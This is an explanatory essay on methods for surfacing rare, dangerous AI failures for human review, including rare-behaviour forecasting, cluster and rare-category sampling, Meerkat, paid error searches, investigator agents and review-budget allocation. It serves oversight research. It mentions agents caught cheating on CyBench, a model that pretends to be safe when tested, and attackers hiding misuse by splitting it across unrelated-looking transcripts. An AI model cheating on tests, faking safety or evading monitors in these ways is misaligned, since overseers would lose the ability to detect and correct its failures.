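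Later events sometimes reveal what a review missed, without anyone going back to check the rest. In breast screening, doctors call a cancer diagnosed between two scheduled screenings an interval cancer. Some interval cancers developed after the last screening, but others were already there and the screening missed them. If a new way of reading scans misses more cancers, more women should be diagnosed with interval cancers.

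A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women used this check on a scheme that reduced radiologists' reading workload. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read those with the highest scores. The trial therefore tested removing the second reader for most scans, while a person still read every scan.

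Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. In the full results, interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. This is good evidence that screening with the reduced workload didn't miss substantially more of the cancers that soon become apparent.

The interval cancer count is weaker evidence about other cancers, because it includes only the misses that come to light before the next screening. The published percentages imply that for every 100 interval cancers in the ordinary group, screening found about 282 cancers. The corresponding numbers for the AI group are 88 and about 363. Screening with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers, while only 12 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones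 that would have gone unnoticed for longer, and some might never have caused harm.

User complaints, reversed decisions and defects found after release could serve the same purpose for AI systems. A developer could randomly assign outputs to full or reduced review and compare how many problems later emerged in each group. This would work for errors that people notice and can trace to their source, such as a wrong refund or a program that crashes. It would be much less useful for a subtle security flaw that nobody exploits for years. For catastrophic failures, the developer would have to wait for the outcome that oversight is supposed to prevent.

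### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

When a failure is too rare for a random audit to find, overseers can't estimate its frequency by counting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses the probability that a query produces the behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't appear when the query is tested. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a one in 100,000 chance of answering it. A single test would record only a refusal, but the probability shows how close the model is to failing.

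The method measures this probability for each query in a test set and takes the ten highest values. It then extrapolates to the larger number of queries expected in deployment. If p(n) is the probability for the worst query in about n, the method assumes that

ln(−ln p(n)) falls in a straight line as ln n rises.

Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the pattern continues, it will be 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about one in 2,400. A developer could therefore estimate the risk before observing any failures.

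Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of extrapolating from the worst ones, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

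An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten either way can help decide whether a failure is likely in a day or in a decade, but it can't be used to certify that the failure won't happen. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and checked for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted there, three times out of four, whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

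The forecasts can estimate failures too rare for a random audit to find because they assume that the worst queries continue the pattern of the slightly less bad ones. They also assume that the test set and the deployment draw on the same kind of queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this is false. If 1,000 test queries are all in English and the worst failures occur in a language that one user in a million writes, the forecast contains no information about those failures. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers would also make the deployment queries differ from the test queries. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance.

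The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that comes close to causing one. Its researchers imagine a program that checks a model's proposed actions and flags any that would be catastrophic. In their toy example, the program flags an action only if 20 internal features of the model are active at once. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. That is too small to measure by sampling in practice, but someone who understood this structure could calculate it.

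The answer depends heavily on whether the features are independent. If a single unusual circumstance switches on all 20 together, the probability could be as high as one in 100. One of the centre's proposed methods allows for some of these connections. It describes the activations in a network's first layer by their averages and how they vary together, approximates how each later layer transforms them, and estimates the probability of a catastrophe from the result. Another method looks for features that are close to independent. But a method that aims for a good overall description of the network can leave out features that matter only in a catastrophe, because they may add almost nothing to a description of its ordinary behaviour.

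So far, these methods have not outperformed importance sampling, which tests inputs that are likelier to cause the failure and weights each result by the inverse of its input's chance of being chosen. They also need a program that detects nearly every catastrophic action without constantly flagging harmless ones, and the Alignment Research Center doesn't yet know how to build one. The center hopes that rough estimates will be enough to expose a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, so its chance of a catastrophic action, though tiny, should be far higher than that of a model that isn't pretending.

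## Which methods bring rare and dangerous cases to people?

To find dangerous cases that nobody has reviewed, people need a selection rule that picks such cases much more often than random sampling would, including those on which a model is confidently wrong. An estimate of how many there are doesn't show where they are. Some rules select from the existing pool by grouping similar cases or starting from a known example. In other methods, people or AI agents search for new cases or create them.

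### Sampling from clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu designed a rule that would not permanently overlook a group like B in the four-group example. Their algorithm first arranges the unlabelled cases in a tree of clusters. The top cluster contains the whole pool, and each split produces smaller clusters of more similar cases. People label random cases, and when the labels show that a cluster is mixed but the clusters below it are purer, the algorithm splits it. It samples next from a cluster chosen with probability proportional to

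(cluster's share of the pool) × (upper limit on its error rate).

A cluster's error rate is the share of its cases that don't have its most common label.

Suppose 90% of a pool of replies falls in one cluster, and people have labelled 300 replies from it, all harmless. The upper limit on that cluster's error rate is then about 1%. The other 10% of the pool is an even mix of harmless and harmful replies, so its error rate is about 50%. The next label comes from the big cluster with probability 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.05), or about 15%, compared with 90% under random sampling. Replies in the big cluster therefore have an enrichment of only 0.17. This stays above zero because more harmless labels can lower the upper limit but never prove that the remaining replies are harmless.

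On images of handwritten digits, the cluster rule gave lower error than uncertainty sampling up to about 2,000 labels, after which uncertainty sampling did better. In a separate test of finding rare classes, Dasgupta and Hsu used the Shuttle dataset, which has 43,500 records in seven classes. The smallest class contained 0.014% of the records, or about six. Finding every class took more than 8,000 labels with random sampling and 880 with the cluster rule. This test didn't include uncertainty sampling.

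The rule saves labels only if cases in the same cluster usually have the same label, which depends on how the developer measures similarity. Simple word counts gave poor clusters for newsgroup posts, so Dasgupta and Hsu had to try other representations. Their guarantee concerns average error, so a few dangerous replies inside a large harmless cluster can go unnoticed.

### Finding a class that nobody has labelled

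In *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004), Pelleg and Moore explain why showing people the strangest cases often fails to uncover useful new kinds. They give the example of a sky survey in which 99.9% of the objects fit current theories and 99% of the rest are strange for dull reasons, such as a satellite crossing the image. Only one object in 100,000 deserves an astronomer's attention. A developer who sorted chatbot replies by strangeness might similarly get mostly garbled text.

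Pelleg and Moore's method, Interleave, fits a set of groups to the data and assigns each case to the group that best explains it. It then goes through the groups in turn, selecting the cases that fit their own group worst for people to review. A case that looks ordinary in the whole pool may stand out within its group. Interleave also has a "background" group for cases that belong nowhere in particular, and it selects 20 cases from this group for each one from an ordinary group.

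On simulated data with ten classes, each half as large as the one before, Interleave found all ten within five rounds of 50 labels. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling because it picked cases that could belong to more than one known group, and these rarely included members of an undiscovered group. In a real sky survey of 1.4 million objects, a person using Interleave would have seen one of the 24 members of the smallest class after labeling just 250 objects. A random sample of 250 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one. On one noisy dataset, however, random sampling was the best strategy in the long run.

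He and Carbonell, in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (2007), look for sudden changes in density instead. If nᵢ is the number of cases within a small fixed distance of case i, its score is

the largest value of nᵢ − nⱼ, over all cases j in its neighbourhood.

A tight group of similar cases in an otherwise smooth region produces a high score. People label the highest-scoring case, and if it isn't from a new class, the algorithm widens the neighbourhood and tries again. The table shows how many labels each method needed before people had seen every class.

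| Dataset | Smallest class | Random | Interleave | Density change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one rare class | 1% | 101 | 35 | 3 |
| Simulated, four rare classes | 2.2% | 83 | 1,190 | 5 |
| Abalone | 0.34% | 483 | 280 | 125 |
| Shuttle (a subset) | 0.13% | 512 | 140 | 87 |

He and Carbonell did not test uncertainty sampling. They suggest that Interleave did so badly in the second row because some of the rare classes lay in regions full of ordinary cases. Many dangerous replies probably lie in such regions too, since they can look much like harmless ones.

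The density rule needs a rough estimate of how common each rare class is, which it uses to set the distance over which it counts neighbours. The estimate needn't be exact. On Abalone, setting the frequencies 10% too low required only one extra label. The rule also assumes that rare cases form compact groups, which is more restrictive. If hundreds of users copy the same trick for getting dangerous answers, their requests may well form such a group, but a single dangerous reply to an unusual question would not.

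### Starting from a known example

If people already have one example of a harm, they can look for more cases like it. Hartford and colleagues did this for word senses, using an example sentence from a dictionary for each sense. Their algorithm represents every sentence as a list of numbers and selects sentence i with probability proportional to

exp(−dᵢ/λ),

where dᵢ is its distance from the example and λ sets how narrow the search is. With λ = 1, a sentence at distance 1 is about 55 times as likely to be selected as one at distance 5. Once people have found a sense in the pool, the algorithm stops searching for it and chooses further sentences mostly by uncertainty.

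When a word's common meaning was 200 times as frequent as its rare one, 100 labels chosen this way gave 11% higher accuracy than random labels and 5% higher than standard active learning. The method didn't significantly improve accuracy on a third of the 21 words, but it didn't reduce it either. It works only if the numerical representation places similar meanings close together.

Hartford and colleagues' algorithm stops searching for a class once the labels show that it is probably rarer than a chosen threshold, because they wanted to ignore obsolete word senses. This would have to change for safety work, since an overseer can't dismiss a lethal instruction just for being rare. For classes missing from the dictionary, the algorithm relies on random labels. Their formula requires about 30,000 of these for a 95% chance of finding a class that makes up 1% of the pool, but 300 are enough for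 any one class of that size.

Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, use several known examples to decide where uncertainty sampling should look:

1. From the cases people have labelled, the algorithm picks ten varied examples of each class, called anchors.
2. It finds the 50 unlabelled cases most similar to each anchor.
3. It keeps up to about 1,000 of these as a small temporary pool.
4. People label the 25 most uncertain cases in that pool, and the algorithm picks new anchors.

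Changing the anchors in each round moves the search to different regions, so it doesn't keep refining the boundary that the first labels suggested. Lesci and Vlachos compared AnchorAL with uncertainty sampling from 10,000 randomly chosen cases in each round. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve for the rare class, which counts both a fast start and a good final classifier. With the same number of labels, AnchorAL scored 64.9 against 54.3 on an agriculture category that made up 0.09% of a collection of Amazon product texts. On toxic comments, which made up 1% of another collection, it scored 99.0 against 94.6. In a separate test on the agriculture category, replacing the anchored pool with a random one of about the same size cut the score from 73.5 to 33.6.

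AnchorAL also outscored uncertainty sampling over the whole pool, but that comparison is less informative because scoring every case was so slow. Uncertainty sampling had collected only 475 labels for the rarer category when its six hours ran out. All runs started with five examples of each rare class, and the simulated labeller made no mistakes. A harm with no known examples would have no anchor, so people would see it only if it happened to resemble something else.

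### Failures spread over many transcripts

Some misuse can't be detected from any single conversation. A user preparing a ransomware attack might ask for a file-encryption program in one conversation and a payment demand in another, and neither request alone would reveal the plan. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) presents Meerkat, a tool for finding such combinations. Meerkat arranges transcripts in a tree of clusters and gives an AI agent the tree and a written description of the violation. The agent inspects suspicious clusters, compares transcripts and scores each by how likely it is to be part of a violation.

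In the hardest biological misuse test, six transcripts from one attack were hidden among about 600. Stein and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when the real cases rank near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.02. A monitor that read each transcript separately scored close to zero, and Meerkat scored 0.142. Meerkat would help reviewers a great deal, but they would still read many harmless transcripts for each real one. In a similar test with a cyberattack, Meerkat ranked transcripts better than chance in one of ten runs at its lowest effort setting and in five of ten at its highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning.

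Meerkat's results on real transcripts are more impressive. Among 464 successful runs on CyBench, a cybersecurity test, it found 16 in which the AI agent had cheated, about four times the rate found in earlier audits. It also examined 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The entry's developers had supplied files that contained the exact answers to at least two tasks. Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that mentioned these files with results from another entry using the same model. The top entry's score then fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and it dropped to 14th place.

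Stein and colleagues confirmed these incidents by hand. They didn't have complete labels for the real transcripts, so they couldn't measure how many violations Meerkat missed. In tests with known answers, an agent without clustering often failed on large collections. But clustering is also a weakness, because an attacker can largely hide related transcripts by making them look unrelated.

### Paying people to search

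People can also search for dangerous cases themselves instead of labelling the ones an algorithm chose. Attenberg and Provost proposed this for finding pages with hate speech or pornography. On all six of their datasets, classifiers trained on equal numbers of rare and common examples improved much faster than those trained by uncertainty sampling. On newsgroup posts, search remained worthwhile until finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In their commercial work, people found several hundred objectionable pages, each at about twice the cost of a label.

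A known example is valuable because it removes the search for a first harmful case, which takes the most labels. In the earlier theoretical example, finding the harmful interval took 10,000 labels on average. If someone supplies one harmful case, a binary search can locate both ends of the interval to within a hundredth of its width using about 40 labels.

Attenberg and Provost only simulated the search, however, by drawing examples at random from each class, whereas real searchers find what they think to look for. This affects measurement as well as training. Attenberg and Provost found that keyword filters also biased their test data. Suppose 80% of hateful pages contain one of the searched terms, and a classifier catches 90% of those but only 10% of the others. On a test set built from the same search, the classifier would appear to catch 90% of hateful pages, when it actually catches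 74%. Weighting can't correct this, because pages without the terms had no chance of being selected.

In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested search with queries that five data scientists suggested for finding four kinds of Amazon review. Using the queries to find the first examples made little difference for the three more common kinds, but clearly helped with film and television reviews, which made up about 6% of the pool. Even there, two queries that seem reasonable, "cinema" and "Rotten tomatoes", found no relevant reviews.

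People can also search directly for confident errors, often called unknown unknowns. According to Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, deliberate searches have exposed many unintended machine behaviours. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned the search into a paid game in which players submitted web pages they thought a classifier would get wrong. Players earned one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error, with larger bonuses when the classifier was more confident. The researchers had other people they trusted check the submissions.

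The incentives took some adjusting. At first, players mostly submitted innocent pages that the classifier called hateful, because these were easier to find. The researchers then set a separate task for hateful pages that the classifier called innocent. They compared the final version with the usual quality check, a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence:

| Classifier | Errors among players' pages | Errors in the usual check |
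|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors that players found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. In the usual check, the classifier had been unsure about most of the pages it got wrong. A new model could learn to classify the players' finds accurately, which suggests that the original classifier had missed whole kinds of pages rather than a few oddities. But players could see the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so the table leaves out the pages they looked at and rejected. It shows that reviewers get more from each submitted page, but it doesn't show that the whole process takes less work.

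*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives searchers more guidance. Its method approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules, then shows workers a rule and asks them to find a case that breaks it. For the chatbot in the earlier example, a rule might be that replies about cleaning are harmless. A worker who saw this rule might well think of mixing bleach with ammonia.

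### Asking about situations that haven't happened

Raters who compare an agent's own behaviour never see situations that the agent avoids. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) addresses this with a method called ReQueST, which generates hypothetical behaviour for people to judge. It selects behaviour in four ways:

- The reward model is most uncertain about it, so a label is likely to change the model.
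- The reward model gives it the highest score, so people can catch bad behaviour that training would encourage.
- The reward model gives it the lowest score, so people can judge unsafe situations without anyone entering them.
- It is unlike earlier examples, whatever its score.

Searching for high-scoring cases can expose a confident error that uncertainty sampling would skip. Agents trained with ReQueST performed at least twice as well as the baselines when moved to new environments with different starting conditions. That result measures task performance, not how many dangerous situations people saw. The method also depends on generating realistic behaviour, and people can't judge a danger that the generator never produces.

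For language models, AI agents can now do much of this searching. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains one model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model produce a described behaviour. For example, a developer might describe a reply that encourages self-harm, and the investigator would look for a prompt that leads to one. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in two kinds of test. It wrote a single prompt for each attempt, so these tests didn't cover failures that develop over a long conversation.

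In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tries to identify it. One of the agent's tools has another model write many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the answers. Some other tools read the target model's internal activations. The task is closer to real oversight than eliciting a behaviour named in advance, but the agent still knows that there is something to find.

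Generated cases don't show how often a failure happens in use. An investigator may need hundreds of attempts to find a prompt that causes a failure but that no user would ever write, or may immediately find one that users write every day. To tell which, a developer must still look at real requests.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What people must supply | What it can find | What stays hidden | Main cost |
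|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster sampling | a measure of similarity | groups that form their own clusters | a few dangerous cases in a harmless cluster | labels for mixed clusters |
| Rare-category detection | similarity and, for the density rule, rough frequencies | new, compact kinds of case | isolated cases | labels for odd but harmless groups |
| Search near known examples | at least one example | more of the same kind | kinds with no example | finding the first example |
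| Clustering with an AI agent | a description of the violation | failures spread over several transcripts | violations outside the description | computing and checks by hand |
| Keyword search | likely wording | recognisable examples | unusual wording | search time and biased test data |
| Payment for confident errors | a working model and trusted judges | errors that people can imagine | errors nobody thinks to try | bonuses and judging |
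| Hypothetical behaviour | a realistic generator | errors in situations an agent avoids | situations the generator can't produce | computing and labels |
| Investigator agents | a described behaviour, or a suspicion that one exists | inputs that trigger it | behaviours the agent doesn't think to test | computing |
| Random review | nothing | any failure that reviewers recognise | most rare failures | a very large number of reviews |

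### Dividing a review budget

No single queue reaches every kind of failure, so a developer has to divide the budget. Suppose a pool of 100,000 replies contains 100 dangerous ones:

- 40 are among 500 replies that a monitor flags as suspected harm.
- 30 are among 5,000 replies that the model is unsure about.
- 20 are in one of 100 new clusters, each with 25 replies unlike anything people have reviewed.
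- 10 are scattered among the other 92,000.

The table compares four ways to spend 1,000 reviews, with each queue sampled at random.

| Division | Dangerous replies seen | Chance of seeing the new danger | Chance of seeing a scattered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uncertain cases | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 500 suspected harm, 500 uncertain | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| 300 suspected harm, 200 uncertain, 200 new clusters, 300 random | 27 | 97% | 3% |
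| All random | 1 | 18% | 10% |

With the second division, reviewers find the largest number of dangerous replies at first, but they never find the new danger. With the third, they almost certainly find it by reviewing two replies from each new cluster, and reading the other 23 replies in its cluster then brings the total to about 45. These numbers are invented and favour clustering, because one small cluster contains most of the danger. If the 20 replies were scattered, reviewers would find little in the new clusters.

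None of the studies described here tests a division among all four queues. The closest evidence is about the random share. Levonian and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling produced the best classifiers but made them look worse than they were on three of the four tasks. Choosing two of every ten reviews at random, and measuring performance only on those, reduced this bias. But it made the estimates less stable, because a budget of 200 labels then included only 40 random ones. Zrnic and Candès use a random share of one half by default, which suits a developer who mainly wants a reliable error rate.

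Some evidence also supports changing the division over time. Attenberg and Provost tested a rule that starts with search and switches to uncertainty sampling once further search brings little improvement. On newsgroup posts, with search costing eight times as much as a label, the rule reached high accuracy more cheaply than either method alone. In CoAct, the reviews reserved for unfamiliar problems found more wrong labels than reviews of the least consistent ones, which supports keeping a share for new clusters. Both studies measured success by accuracy or errors found, without giving extra weight to dangerous errors.

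A developer could therefore set the random share first, according to how low an error rate the audit has to confirm. It could then give the rest to the queues where a review is most likely to prevent serious harm. Reviews of suspected harm will usually look most productive on this measure, so the developer needs to protect the share for new clusters. That share would look wasteful after a hundred harmless clusters in a row, even if the next one contained a danger that no other queue would reveal.

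### Can people find a failure that nobody has described?

A critic could say that searching only confirms existing fears, because keywords, investigator prompts and Meerkat's descriptions all come from someone who already has a failure in mind. Attenberg and colleagues mention web pages expressing hatred of data miners, a real case that few people would have thought to search for.

Broad descriptions help to some extent. Meerkat can look for "answers that people could combine to do harm" without a list of every possible harm. But the agent must still recognise harm, and it may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

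Cluster-based selection doesn't require a description of the failure. In Pelleg and Moore's system, the expert can invent a new label whenever something unfamiliar appears, and the algorithm uses it in the next round. The method does require a measure of similarity. If that measure puts advice about bleach and water in the same cluster as advice about bleach and ammonia, it can hide a danger, just as an incomplete list of failures can.

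Random review can reveal failures that searches by description or similarity miss, because it relies on neither. It finds rare failures slowly, but one example can be enough to start a much faster search. Once a reviewer finds a page of hatred towards data miners, people can search for similar pages, use that page as an anchor and describe it to an investigator agent.
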